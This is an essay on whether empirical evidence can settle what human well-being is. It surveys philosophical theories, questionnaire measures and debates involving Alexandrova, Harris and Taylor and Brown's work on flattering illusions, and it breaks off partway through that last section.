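# Can Empirical Evidence Settle What Human Well-Being Is?

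## What well-being is and how it is measured

Well-being, also called "welfare", "flourishing" or "the human good", is what is good in itself for a person. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it consists in. Psychologists and economists began studying it much later, with different methods. According to the philosopher Erik Angner's *The Politics of Happiness*, the systematic study of happiness dates from the beginning of the twentieth century but has grown quickly only in the last few decades, and researchers typically ask people direct questions. The British Treasury has approved the appraisal of policy in terms of well-being and uses life satisfaction as its main measure (Michael Plant, *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, 2025). It is still disputed whether evidence of this kind could ever settle what well-being is, or whether researchers need to know what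 it is before they can count anything as evidence.

The important words in the definition are "good for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Moral goodness also differs from being good for someone. Giving to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people who get the help, but it may or may not be good for the donor. Some philosophers, including Aristotle, think that acting virtuously is part of a person's own good. That is a claim about what well-being contains, and someone could deny it without misunderstanding the word.

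Happiness should also be distinguished from well-being. In everyday speech, "happiness" usually refers to a state of mind, often a passing one, such as contentment or good spirits. Philosophers have sometimes used the word for everything good in a life, so that a person could have a happy life while feeling miserable for most of it. To avoid confusion, "happiness" here means the state of mind. Feeling good may be the whole of well-being, one part of it, or only a sign of it. A researcher who treats the two words as synonyms assumes that it is the whole.

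### Constituents, causes and indicators

A constituent of well-being is part of it, whereas a cause produces well-being without being part of it. Brad Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* gives money, medicine and sleep as examples of things that are good only as means. An indicator is something observable that tends to go with well-being, so researchers can use it to estimate well-being, which they cannot observe directly.

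Friendship could be a constituent of well-being, a cause of it, or an indicator of it. Hooker counts it as a constituent, which means that more friendship makes a life to that extent better for the person living it, apart from any other benefits friends bring. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself will call friendship a cause, and probably a reliable one. Friendship might also be an indicator. If cheerful, healthy people find it easier to make and keep friends, then having many friends is a sign that a life is going well for other reasons.

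Suppose a survey shows that people with more close friends report higher satisfaction with their lives. The correlation fits all of these readings. If researchers could provide friends to randomly chosen lonely people, and those people became more satisfied, friendship would have to be more than a by-product of cheerfulness. But the experiment would leave open whether the friendships were worth anything to them beyond the satisfaction they produced.

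Asking people what they value leaves the same ambiguity. In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2013) points out that a person who ranks friendship first might mean that she most values feeling satisfied with her friendships, or that she most values being happy and sees friends as the surest way to it. He thinks it more plausible that people who cared mainly about their experiences would say so directly. That seems right, but it is a judgment about how people talk.

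Hooker uses a thought experiment to distinguish the constituents of well-being from its causes. It compares two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of some candidate good, such as knowledge. If that life is no better for the person, the candidate is not a constituent. If it is better, the extra knowledge might have brought extra pleasure, and the pleasure might explain the whole difference. Hooker answers that people gain one good without gaining the others often enough for the comparison to be fair. Important knowledge, for example, can make people unhappy and lose them friends.

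A criterion of well-being is the standard by which someone counts a state or a life as a case of doing well. A theory of well-being is a general account of what its constituents are, and usually of why those things are good for people. People often have a criterion without a theory. For example, a physiotherapist might count a patient as doing better once he can walk to the shops without pain. A measure is a procedure, such as a questionnaire, that assigns scores to represent well-being. The philosopher Gil Hersch stresses in *Well-Being Coherentism* that theories and measures are separate matters. Two researchers can agree that well-being consists in states of mind but disagree about whether to ask people for a verdict on their whole lives or to add up how they feel from moment to moment.

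### The main theories

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, where "pleasure" covers any experience that feels good. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine. If you plugged into it for the rest of your life, you would have whatever experiences you liked best, such as that of writing a great novel, and you wouldn't know you were on a machine. Many people think plugging in would be a mistake, even considering only their own good. Hedonists can reply that this intuition itself helps people get pleasure, because they enjoy activities more when they believe those activities matter for reasons other than pleasure.

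On desire theories, a person does well to the extent that she gets what she wants, even if she never finds out. Economists adopted this view partly because pleasures are hard to measure, while choices can be observed. But people can want things that seem to do them no good, such as a saucer of mud for its own sake, an example Hooker mentions. Counting only the desires of well-informed people does not obviously solve this problem. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

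The life satisfaction theory identifies well-being with a person's own favourable judgment of her life as a whole. L. W. Sumner, its leading proponent, adds that the judgment must be informed and autonomous. Plant objects that it makes well-being too easy to change. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which you have, and decide today that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not. On this theory your well-being has gone from the maximum to the minimum overnight, although nothing in your life is different except your opinion of it. (Plant also argues that the theory is really a desire theory, because the only way to judge how your life is going is to compare it with how you want it to go.)

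Objective list theorists name several goods and hold that at least some of them benefit people whether or not they want them. Hooker's list is pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Such lists fit well with what most people would say about a good life. The objection, in the words of *Perfectionism*, is that the result is "just a list and not much of a theory at all", with no explanation of why each item belongs on it.

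Perfectionists hold that well-being consists of developing characteristically human capacities, such as the capacity to reason, and that knowledge and achievement are good for people because they develop these capacities. Bradford (2017) defends the view in *Problems for Perfectionism*, but admits that it has relatively few defenders and many critics. Pain is a particular problem for perfectionism, because a toothache is plainly bad for the person who has it, but it is hard to say which human capacity it stunts. In *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, Fletcher (2022) examines perfectionist explanations of why pain is bad, including Bradford's, which he considers the most sophisticated, and concludes that none of them accounts for every pain that is bad for us.

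### The questionnaires

Much of the data concerns subjective well-being, which comprises people's feelings and their evaluations of their own lives. The simplest surveys contain a single question about life evaluation. Plant gives a common version: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", with answers from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). On the Cantril ladder, respondents rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. The *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by life evaluations of this sort, so Plant calls its title a misnomer.

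The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues published in 1985, uses five statements instead of one question. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the researcher adds up the ratings. The first statement is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." Both this scale and the ladder fit the life satisfaction theory best, since respondents apply whatever standards they like. The fit is imperfect, however, because another of the five statements is about having got the important things one wants in life, which also fits a desire theory.

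Other researchers try to record feelings closer to the time when people have them. In experience sampling, respondents carry a device that beeps now and then, and they rate how happy they are when it does. The day reconstruction method is less intrusive. People divide a day into episodes and say how each one felt. Adler describes a study in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators used this method with working women in Texas. The women rated every episode from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much") on scales such as "happy" and "frustrated/annoyed". The researchers averaged three of the scales to score positive feeling and six others to score negative feeling. A hedonist would choose these kinds of measures. Some well-known survey questions are harder to classify. Respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, say whether they are "very happy", "pretty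 happy" or "not too happy", all things taken together. A person might answer by consulting her mood or by reviewing her circumstances.

The psychologist Carol Ryff developed her scales of psychological well-being because she thought researchers had paid too much attention to feeling good and too little to functioning well, which psychologists call eudaimonic well-being. Her six scales cover autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, personal growth, positive relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. Respondents might rate, for example, how far they agree that their lives have been a continuous process of learning and change. Perfectionism is the theory of well-being closest to these scales, because most of the six look like human capacities functioning well, though one could equally read them as an objective list.

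Flourishing indices cover even more. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed in 2011 that his field should address positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. An index by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has five headings, which cover how happy and satisfied people are, their health in body and mind, their sense of meaning, their moral character, and their relationships with others. Respondents answer two questions on each, from 0 to 10, including one about how content they are with their friendships. These are objective lists in survey form. They differ from each other and from Hooker's list (neither has a heading for knowledge), so choosing the headings involves some philosophy.

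These last two kinds of measure are an imperfect fit for objective theories. If friendship or growth is good for people whatever they think about it, their well-being depends on whether they have it, but the questionnaires record whether they believe they have it. Hooker observes that a person can feel satisfied while deluded about almost everything except the feeling. Plant similarly points out that Aristotle would not have taken someone's belief that her life is meaningful as much evidence that she was living virtuously.

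No questionnaire on this list is specific to desire theories. The natural data for these theories are people's choices, or their survey answers about what they would choose or how much they would pay.

### One score, several defences

None of these pairings is required. Plant notes that social scientists who favour life satisfaction scores have incompatible reasons for doing so. Some are hedonists who think the scores are a good guide to how people feel, while others reject hedonism and think that what counts is a person's own judgement of her life. Diener's influential 1984 definition of subjective well-being grouped together positive feeling, negative feeling and life satisfaction. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, argues that this was a mistake because the components come from philosophical traditions that are hard to reconcile.

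Angner and Adler have pressed the point furthest. Angner, as Hersch reports, proposed in 2011 that someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfied preferences, and who gives states of mind no weight in themselves, could still use questions about happiness and satisfaction as imperfect, indirect measures of it. (He had suggested something else a year earlier: Angner (2010), in *Subjective well-being*, interpreted such measures as presupposing that well-being is a matter of having the mental states one desires.)

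Adler defends these surveys in two ways. The first starts from the idea that well-being is getting what you prefer. Most people know fairly well how healthy they are and how their friendships and work are going, so a high score is decent evidence that they are getting much of what they want. The second defence treats the score as evidence about experience. A person who rates her happiness 7 out of 7 is probably in a good mood and not in pain. This defence has a strong form, on which well-being consists entirely of good experiences, and a weak form, on which they are one component of it.

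Adler himself rejects the first defence. Suppose Phyllis has a higher income, Gina has cleaner air, and both rate their satisfaction at 7. To work out from this what clean air is worth to them, a researcher has to assume that they rank combinations of income and air in the same way, that they use the numbers in the same way, and that each based her answer on that ranking. Adler grants that the defence makes sense but objects to the quality of the evidence, and he thinks it better to ask people about their preferences directly. Hersch argues that, conceptually, any measure of well-being can represent any theory of it. He thinks that, as a result, work on theory and work on measurement each depend on the other being done first.

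The choice of theory also affects what counts as a wrong answer. Suppose a man rates his life at 9, unaware that his wife has been unfaithful for years. If well-being is pleasant experience, the 9 may be right. If it is getting what he wants, and he wants a faithful wife, the 9 is too high, even if he gave it sincerely. Sumner holds a life satisfaction theory but would also consider the 9 too high, because the man would not be satisfied if he knew.

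## The argument that evidence needs a prior criterion

Two people could know everything about the man who rates his life at 9, his wife's affair included, and still disagree about whether the 9 is right. A general argument starts from cases like this:

1. Data bear on what constitutes well-being only if someone counts some of the observed states as cases of well-being.
2. Counting them so takes a criterion of well-being.
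3. Rival criteria count the same data differently.
4. The data do not themselves choose between the criteria, and any further test of the criteria needs a criterion of its own.
5. So data alone do not fix the constituents of well-being.

Someone can accept this argument and still think that the surveys are honest, the samples large and the statistics sound, because it would apply even to perfect data.

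### What would defeat each premise

Premise 1 would be false if a finding could bear on what constitutes well-being without anyone first judging who is doing well or badly. Suppose a perfectionist holds that well-being consists in exercising a certain capacity, and psychologists discover that no human being has it. The discovery seems to threaten the theory without any such judgment, but the perfectionist could accept it and conclude that nobody has ever done well. Anyone who calls that conclusion absurd is already counting some people as doing well. Findings about intuitions are a better candidate for a counterexample. If experiments showed that people refuse Nozick's experience machine only because they dislike change, hedonists would have one fewer objection to answer. But the experiments would matter only because they discredited an earlier judgment about which of two lives is better.

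Premise 2 looks false if "criterion" means something like a definition, because anyone can see without a theory that a healthy, loved child is doing better than a child in constant pain. But people can apply a criterion they have never put into words, as the physiotherapist does. To refute the premise, one would need a way to sort lives into better and worse without any standard, even an unstated one. A brain scanner does not provide this, because somebody must first decide which scans belong to people who are doing well.

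Premise 3 is partly an empirical claim. If contented people always had good friends, important knowledge and real achievements, and discontented people always lacked them, most criteria would rank lives in the same order, and it would hardly matter for policy which criterion was right. The question about constituents would still be open, as it was in the example of friendship.

Premise 4 is the most important premise and the most disputed. Everyone can reject a criterion that contradicts itself, but many criteria are consistent. To refute the premise, a critic needs a way to choose among the consistent criteria without presupposing one of them. Some philosophers think science could discover what well-being is, much as chemists discovered what water is. Others think theories and measures of well-being can correct each other without either coming first.

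### An invented example

Suppose a psychologist compares people who have flattering views of themselves with people who see themselves accurately. (Psychologists have done such studies and dispute what they show.) She scores both groups from 0 to 10 on three things, each of which some theory would count as part of well-being.

| | Flattering self-views | Accurate self-views |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment | 7 | 5 |
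| Social adaptability | 6 | 5 |
| Self-knowledge | 3 | 7 |
| Average with equal weights | 5.33 | 5.67 |
| Average with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

With equal weights, the accurate people are doing better. If she keeps the same scores but gives contentment half the weight, adaptability three tenths and self-knowledge one fifth, the flattered people are doing better.

Ordinary weights are enough to produce this reversal. The flattered people are 2 points ahead on contentment, 1 point ahead on adaptability and 4 points behind on self-knowledge. If the weights on these are *c*, *s* and *k*, and add up to 1, the flattered group's lead is 2*c* + *s* − 4*k*. The accurate people come out ahead whenever self-knowledge gets more than a third of the weight, and the flattered people do whenever it gets less than a fifth. In between, the result depends on how she divides the rest between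 contentment and adaptability. A hedonist, who gives self-knowledge no weight of its own, will rank the flattered people higher.

More data of the same kind would not tell her which weights to use. A larger sample would make the six scores more precise. Following both groups for ten years might show that the flattered lose their friends, which would change the scores, but she would still have to weight them. She could also ask everyone how satisfied they are with their lives and calculate which weights on contentment, adaptability and self-knowledge best predict the answers. But by using those weights, she would adopt satisfaction as her criterion. If she instead based the weights on a poll of how much people think each thing matters, she would adopt their preferences as her criterion.

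Even adding up the scores assumes that each one contributes independently of the others. Sumner might discount contentment that rests on a false picture of oneself. The value of the 7 for contentment would then depend on the 3 for self-knowledge, and a simple sum with fixed weights can't express that.

### Insufficient, irrelevant, or no fact to find

The argument supports only the claim that data alone do not determine what well-being consists of. It does not support the further claims that data are irrelevant to what well-being is, or that there is no fact about what it is.

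Data seem to make a difference when combined with value judgments, so needing a prior criterion would not make them irrelevant. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, points out that developmental psychologists regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know what happens to orphans in institutions. Researchers who know how people's lives go after divorce have also come to see it as an opportunity for personal growth as well as a loss. The orphan example is ambiguous, since attachment could matter as a cause of later health and happiness rather than as a constituent of well-being. The divorce research supports her point better. Someone who assumed that divorce could only be a harm would measure only shock and loneliness in the first months. If she then saw what people do years later, she might change her mind about what to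 count as doing well after a marriage ends, and both her earlier values and the facts would have contributed to that change.

The claim that there is no fact to find needs a different kind of extra premise, for instance that data could establish every fact. Many people reject that premise. Mathematicians do not use measurement to establish that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The philosopher Thomas Nagel holds that some value judgments are simply true, without any physical fact that makes them true. His example is that a world in which everyone was as miserable as possible would be worse than one in which everyone was happy. He may be mistaken, but showing that he is would require an argument about the nature of value, not about the limits of questionnaires.

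### Hume, Moore and the ancient sceptics

David Hume complained that moralists pass from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. On the usual reading, he meant that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. The argument about criteria concerns what is good for a person, which may leave open what anybody ought to do, and it concerns evidence rather than entailment. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Alexandrova quotes, observes that evidence doesn't entail scientific theories either, since theories always go beyond the data that support them. If missing entailments were the only problem, theories of well-being would be no worse off than theories in physics. According to the argument about criteria, they are worse off because, without a criterion, the data do not even make one theory more probable than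 another.

In his open question argument of 1903, G. E. Moore concluded that goodness is not identical to pleasantness or any other natural property, because someone who agrees that a thing has the property can still sensibly ask whether it is good. One can ask a similar question about the flattered group ("They're contented, but are they doing well?"). Many philosophers reject Moore's conclusion because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Those philosophers can still accept premises 1 to 4. Well-being may be nothing but contentment, and the claim is only that a table of contentment scores would not reveal this.

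Data often fit more than one theory, which philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose a survey finds that people with long commutes are worse off. Alexandrova notes that the commute may be to blame, or that the commuters may have been grim to start with. Researchers can reduce this doubt by measuring stress hormones or, one might add, by following people whose offices move. None of this evidence would settle whether being worse off consists in having more bad moods or in being less satisfied with one's life. Researchers could disagree about that even if they agreed completely about what commuting does to people.

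Premise 4 most resembles the problem of the criterion, which ancient Greek sceptics raised about knowledge in general. To tell true beliefs from false ones we seem to need a reliable method, but to know that a method is reliable we seem to need some true beliefs to check it against. Physicists face the same circle and have still learned a good deal, so the circle alone is not enough to support premise 4. Its defenders therefore need to explain why well-being is different. They can point out that, unlike measures of well-being, instruments for measuring length mostly agree, and that when they disagree, people's choice between them does not usually depend on what they think is worth having. They also need only a more modest conclusion than the sceptics wanted. The sceptics' problem threatens every belief, whereas the argument about criteria would still be sound if people knew what well-being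 is, provided that they did not learn it from data alone.

### Mixed claims

The argument is about findings that Alexandrova calls mixed claims. By her definition, a claim is mixed if it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. ("Prudential" judgments are about what is good for a person.) "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim. A researcher can time the commute with a watch, but to measure well-being she needs a view of what it is. She may not notice that she has one. If she uses a life satisfaction scale because the founders of her research programme did, she has adopted their judgment about what well-being is.

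The judgment limits what she can find. Alexandrova observes that psychologists who use life satisfaction scales cannot find that someone who constantly complains is doing well. Those who measure only pleasant and unpleasant feelings cannot find that a tortured artist is doing well, however eagerly the artist endorses her life. A strict Aristotelian who built a test of virtue into her measure would inevitably find very little well-being in a community of sociopaths. These examples illustrate premise 3, since the same artist could score well on one questionnaire and badly on another.

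Values enter science in other ways too, as when an ethics committee forbids an experiment or a regulator demands more evidence before approving a risky drug. Alexandrova argues that mixed claims are different because the value judgment is part of the finding. Uwe Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that mixed claims are a familiar case. Scientists often choose what to study on the basis of values, and a psychologist who defines well-being as life satisfaction has in effect chosen to study life satisfaction instead of happiness. He adds that one could treat definition as a step before science starts, in which case the science itself might be free of values. This is a reasonable way to draw the boundary, but it does not answer the argument about criteria, because a criterion chosen before the science starts does not come from the data.

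Michael Prinzing's *Positive psychology is value-laden* shows how common value judgments are in positive psychology, the field Seligman is credited with founding to study what makes life worth living. Seligman has written in one book that the field "describes rather than prescribes", yet that book opens with a promise to help its readers flourish. Prinzing wants psychologists to state and defend these judgments in their papers, as they do their statistical methods, rather than give them up.

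He considers two ways psychologists could try to do without value judgments. One is to let people define well-being for themselves, as Diener and his colleagues recommended. But Diener's measures of subjective well-being include pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and not everyone thinks that feeling pleasant is what matters. Millions of people visit Auschwitz knowing that it will distress them, because they think such an experience belongs in a meaningful life. Researchers could instead drop feelings and ask only how well people's lives are going by their own standards. But respondents who care only about pleasure will make mistakes by those standards, because people remember past pleasures badly, giving too much weight to the most intense and most recent moments. The principle that each person should judge her own life is also a value judgment, though it is so widely accepted in liberal democracies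 that it may not look like one.

The other way out is to study happiness as a mere state of mind instead of studying well-being. Prinzing cites experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Phillips and his colleagues in which people did not treat happiness as only a state of mind. They judged someone to be happier if she was living a morally good or meaningful life than if she was living a less admirable one in the same state of mind. Psychologists could reply that they will use "happiness" in a technical sense, as physicists do with "light". Prinzing answers that readers will take the findings to be about the happiness they care about, and that psychologists who ignore this when defining the word have changed the subject. That is too harsh on research into moods, which is worth doing for its own sake. But he is right that we can't draw conclusions about the human good from such research without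 adding the premise that being in a good mood is part of that good.

### Restating findings as conditionals

This argument seems easy to escape. Instead of asserting that happiness can harm well-being, a psychologist could write, "If well-being is good functioning over a whole life, then happiness can harm it." Alexandrova derives this proposal from *The Structure of Science* (1961) by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. He distinguished appraising something, or judging it by an ideal that one endorses, from estimating how far it has the features that the ideal requires. A psychologist can estimate how much good functioning someone's life contains without holding that good functioning is what makes a life go well.

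Alexandrova objects that the psychologist must still decide what to put after the "if". The psychologist could use her community's idea of well-being, but members of the same community disagree. She could try every idea in turn, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God and well-being as a meditative state. Or she could leave the choice to philosophers or elected politicians, but value judgments keep coming up during the research. A team that defines well-being as authentic happiness has to decide which happiness is authentic, and economists who rely on preferences have to decide which ones to disregard. Alexandrova also thinks it a waste to exclude scientists from these decisions, since they learned some of what they know about values from studying the facts.

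Peters answers each point. The psychologist can use the majority's idea and report how many people reject it. She can pick an idea because nobody has studied it yet, which is a scientific reason and not a judgment that the idea is correct. And philosophers or politicians who do their job properly will ask scientists what they have learned. Alexandrova also worries that scientists will fail to notice their own value judgments, and that they will impose conceptions of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Peters thinks conditionals would solve both problems, because readers can see a stated condition and are not told to accept it.

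Peters's case is the stronger one as a recommendation about how to write up results, although a fully honest "if" clause might run to several pages once it included every decision about authenticity or which preferences to disregard. But conditionals don't help us find out what well-being is. In the invented example, the accurate people are doing better if all three goods count equally, and the flattered people are doing better if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A psychologist could publish any number of correct statements like these, and nobody could tell from them who is doing better. To work that out, we have to assert one of the conditions, and the data are the same whichever one we choose.

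A scientist might say that she doesn't want to assert any of them and is only curious about what correlates with what. In a shorter piece, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova replies that scientists speak with public authority. Someone who announces that happy workers are more productive should expect employers to use the result to screen for miserable people and fire them. That is a good reason for scientists to be careful, but it does not show that the curious scientist is mistaken about what her data mean.

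Alexandrova's remedy is for researchers to make their value judgments explicit, check whether the finding holds on all the main conceptions of well-being, and, if it does not, put the choice to a discussion that includes the people whose well-being is at stake. She cites the British statistics office, which between 2010 and 2012 asked the public whether its proposed list of domains gave a complete picture of well-being. The resulting measure includes happiness, life satisfaction, life expectancy and educational achievement. She claims that such a process makes a measure trustworthy, but does not claim that it makes the measure correct. If the public had agreed on weights for the two groups in the example, that would have settled which weights the office should use, but the public could still have been wrong about who was better off.

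### Flanagan's labels

The philosopher Owen Flanagan arrived at something like conditional restatement from a different direction. He took part in meetings between scientists and the Dalai Lama, and became sceptical of reports that brain scans of expert meditators had shown Buddhists to be unusually happy. In his book *The Bodhisattva's Brain* (2011) he attaches a superscript to words such as "happiness" to record whose conception he means. Coseru, reviewing *The Bodhisattva's Brain*, mentions eudaimonia^Buddha, eudaimonia^Aristotle and, less solemnly, being-in-a-good-mood^American. ("Eudaimonia" is Aristotle's word for flourishing.)

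The labels help prevent us from confusing different kinds of happiness. Suppose a scan shows unusual activity in a monk's brain while he meditates, and similar activity in American students goes with cheerfulness. A journalist might conclude that the monk is extremely happy. But equanimity and compassion, which Buddhists prize, may not be much like cheerfulness, and on Flanagan's account they depend partly on how someone lives, not just on how he feels. Coseru reports Flanagan's view that there is no universal state of genuine happiness for a brain scan to detect, since Buddhists, Aristotelians, hedonists and Trappist monks have different ideas of flourishing. In his own description of the book, Flanagan says he wants to undermine "glib claims about neuroscience" and what it can reveal about human flourishing.

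A label has the same limitation as an "if" clause. A neuroscientist could in principle show that meditation produces happiness^Buddha and that a well-paid job produces happiness^American. A young man choosing between a monastery and a bank would then know what to expect from each, but he would still have to decide which kind of happiness was worth having. Flanagan does not think the labels settle that question. Coseru says he wants philosophers to read across traditions and ask which ways of living are better than others.

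### Harris and his critics

The best-known opponent of this argument is Sam Harris, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, whose book *The Moral Landscape* (2010) is subtitled *How Science Can Determine Human Values*. In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, Harris (2011) argues that values depend on conscious minds, because only conscious minds can experience well-being and suffering. He adds that minds are part of nature and subject to its laws, and concludes that questions about values have right and wrong answers that potentially fall within the scope of science.

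The philosopher Russell Blackford objected that Harris's starting point, the value of well-being, "is not an empirical finding". Harris does not deny this, but replies that scientists also start from values, such as respect for evidence and logical consistency, and that nobody thinks worse of science for it. He thinks it makes no sense to deny that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad.

He also compares well-being with health. Doctors cannot define health precisely, their definition keeps changing, and they have no single scale for it. What counts as healthy can even depend on the patient. A neurologist would think it absurd if an ordinary man asked for a full examination because he could jump only 30 inches, but a professional basketball player who used to jump 40 inches would have cause for concern. Medicine is still a science, and Harris sees no reason to hold the study of well-being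 to a higher standard.

Harris's critics were not persuaded. In Preposterous Universe's *Morality, Health, and Science*, the physicist Sean Carroll accepted the comparison with health but said that he does not know what a unit of health is either, and that the argument about health has the same flaw as the argument about morality. In 2013 Harris invited the public to submit essays refuting him. Why Evolution Is True's *Sam Harris and the Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014) reports that more than 400 people entered and that the judge, Blackford, chose an essay by the philosopher Ryan Born. Born argued that scientists' starting values only motivate and frame their inquiries, whereas Harris's moral axioms decide the answers in advance. That seems right. Respect for evidence does not commit a physicist to any particular theory of gravity, but a person who starts from the premise that only conscious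 experience matters has already rejected several theories of well-being.

Medicine illustrates premise 2 well. Doctors once classified masturbation as a disease, and psychiatrists did the same with homosexuality. Prinzing argues that these were mistakes of evaluation, since neither condition is necessarily bad for anyone, and that they lasted because people did not question the values behind them. Data about the lives of gay people could help to show that homosexuality did them no harm, but only to someone who had a view about what harm is. So Harris is right that a science can rely on a criterion that it did not get from data. This is consistent with the argument about criteria, which does not imply that the study of well-being is unscientific.

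Some of Harris's critics claim more than they need to. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Sam Harris, the Naturalistic Fallacy, and the Slipperiness of "Well-Being"* accuses him of the naturalistic fallacy, a charge that goes back to Moore. A critic can set that charge aside, grant that everyone should promote well-being, and still ask Harris what it consists in. Blackford also raised this problem in *The measurement, or metric, problem* (2011), a post on his blog Metamagician3000. He wrote that "well-being" is a fuzzy stand-in for more precise concepts that nobody has specified, though he saw no harm in using the word. In his review he added that if it is shorthand for a sum of deeper values, people could legitimately disagree about what those values are and how to weight them.

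Harris answers that such disagreements are small. An orthopaedist who treats basketball players and one who treats yoga teachers may differ about the value of flexibility, but they agree that smallpox is bad for health. This is his strongest point, and it restricts premise 3, because in extreme cases practically every criterion leads to the same verdict. Nobody needs to decide how much self-knowledge matters before concluding that a famine is bad for people. Much research on well-being, however, compares people who are all doing tolerably well, like the two groups in the example. Those groups are about a third of a point apart on one set of weights and half a point apart, in the other direction, on another.

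For these cases, Harris predicts that if people could sample every possible state of experience and remember them all perfectly, they would mostly agree about which were best. They might, but nobody can run the experiment, and anyone who took its result as decisive would be using informed preference as a criterion. He also imagines a painless alteration of everyone's brain, after which people who used to enjoy cruelty would realise they had been wrong, because they had not known what they were missing. Their testimony would be weaker evidence than he supposes, because they would say the same thing if the alteration had instead given them a passion for counting blades of grass.

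## Do flattering illusions make people mentally healthy?

In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), the social psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mildly flattering illusions promote mental health. Most theorists had held that mental health includes seeing things as they are. Much of the dispute that followed was about experiments and surveys, but it was also about which criteria of mental health to use, a question that goes back to a list Marie Jahoda drew up in 1958.

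### Jahoda's six criteria

Jahoda, another social psychologist, wrote her review for a commission that was surveying mental health in the United States with the authority of Congress. The commission wanted to know what "mental health" means when it means more than not being ill. Jahoda (1958), in *Current Concepts of Positive Mental Health*, sorted the answers she found into six groups:

- attitudes towards oneself, including whether one's idea of oneself is correct
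- growth, development and self-actualisation, or realising one's potential
- integration, which includes a unifying outlook on life and resistance to stress
- autonomy
- perception of reality
- mastery of one's environment, which includes the ability to love, work and solve problems

Many of the writers Jahoda reviewed treated it as practically an axiom that mentally healthy people perceive accurately. Jahoda thought the word "correct" caused trouble, because one person can notice a landscape's shapes and another its colours without either being mistaken. She preferred to speak of perception that is relatively free from "need-distortion", meaning that people can take in unwelcome facts without altering them to suit their wishes. In her example, a healthy parent who hopes a child is doing well at school looks for evidence and accepts it even if it is disappointing, while a less healthy one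 doesn't look, or rejects what he finds. By this standard a person can be wrong about herself and still be healthy, as long as she would accept better evidence.

Jahoda also rejected some popular criteria, including statistical normality. If "normal" means "as people ought to be", it is only another word for "healthy". If it means "usual", the criterion gives wrong answers, since it would make a storm trooper in Nazi Germany a model of good adjustment. Experiments had also shown that hungry people tend to see food where there is none, but that is no reason to call someone abnormal for seeing correctly.

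She added that nobody can calculate a norm without making other judgments first. A researcher has to choose a population, and she would not lump children together with adults. She also has to choose what to measure, and she would care more about how often people hallucinate than about how fast they can cross out every letter *a* on a page. Averages do not tell her to make either choice. (This is the premise that counting cases of well-being takes a criterion, applied to mental health.)

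Jahoda was almost as critical of using happiness as a criterion of mental health. How happy people are depends partly on events they can't control, and she thought it naive to call someone unhealthy for being unhappy in terrible circumstances. She was willing to consider a happy disposition as a criterion, but not how happy someone is at a particular time.

### What Smith thought research could do

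The psychologist M. Brewster Smith, who had commented on Jahoda's drafts, spoke at a conference in Iowa in 1959 about how to choose among such criteria. In *Recent Contributions of Research to the Development of the Concept*, he described mental health as "personality evaluated" and said that psychologists would still have to choose the values they evaluate it by, whatever their research found. He agreed with Jahoda that being average does not make a person mentally healthy, because it is easy to imagine a whole population that is mentally ill to some degree.

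Abraham Maslow tried to find out what healthy people are like by studying people who had realised their potential, including Lincoln, Beethoven, Einstein and Eleanor Roosevelt. He found, among other things, that they perceived reality more efficiently than other people. Smith objected that Maslow had picked people he admired, and not others who had realised their potential, such as Napoleon, so his list of traits reflected his own values more than the nature of mental health.

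Smith had more respect for a study by the psychologist Frank Barron, who asked professors to rate about 80 male graduate students for their soundness as people. Psychologists then assessed the students for three days and made their own ratings. Correct perception of reality was associated with soundness in both sets of ratings. But the students the professors considered sound tended to be stable and rather unresponsive, while the psychologists gave credit for friendliness and lack of affectation. Smith saw the beginnings of a consensus about values where the two groups agreed, but the ratings could not show which group was right when they disagreed.

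Smith still thought research could help people choose. Once they agree on something they value, research can tell them how to get more of it and how much of other valuable things they would have to give up, which may change their minds. He gave the example of a national survey in which better-educated Americans reported more shortcomings and more problems in their marriages than others, but were also happier, even after the researchers allowed for income. From this and related findings, Smith concluded that being aware of one's problems is part of good mental health. The survey gives anyone who regarded self-criticism as a symptom a reason to reconsider. But Smith had to assume that satisfaction is a sign of health, and education may have caused both the self-criticism and the satisfaction.

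### Three illusions

Taylor and Brown define an illusion as a lasting pattern of error in one direction. They claim that three illusions are common among normal people: thinking too well of themselves, exaggerating their control over events, and being too optimistic about their futures.

Their evidence for the first is that people say favourable words describe them better than they describe the average person, and unfavourable words less well. People also think they drive better than others. Most people can't be better than most people, so Taylor and Brown conclude that these opinions are partly illusory. They also cite an experiment in which people taking part in a group task rated themselves as friendlier, warmer and more assertive than observers rated them.

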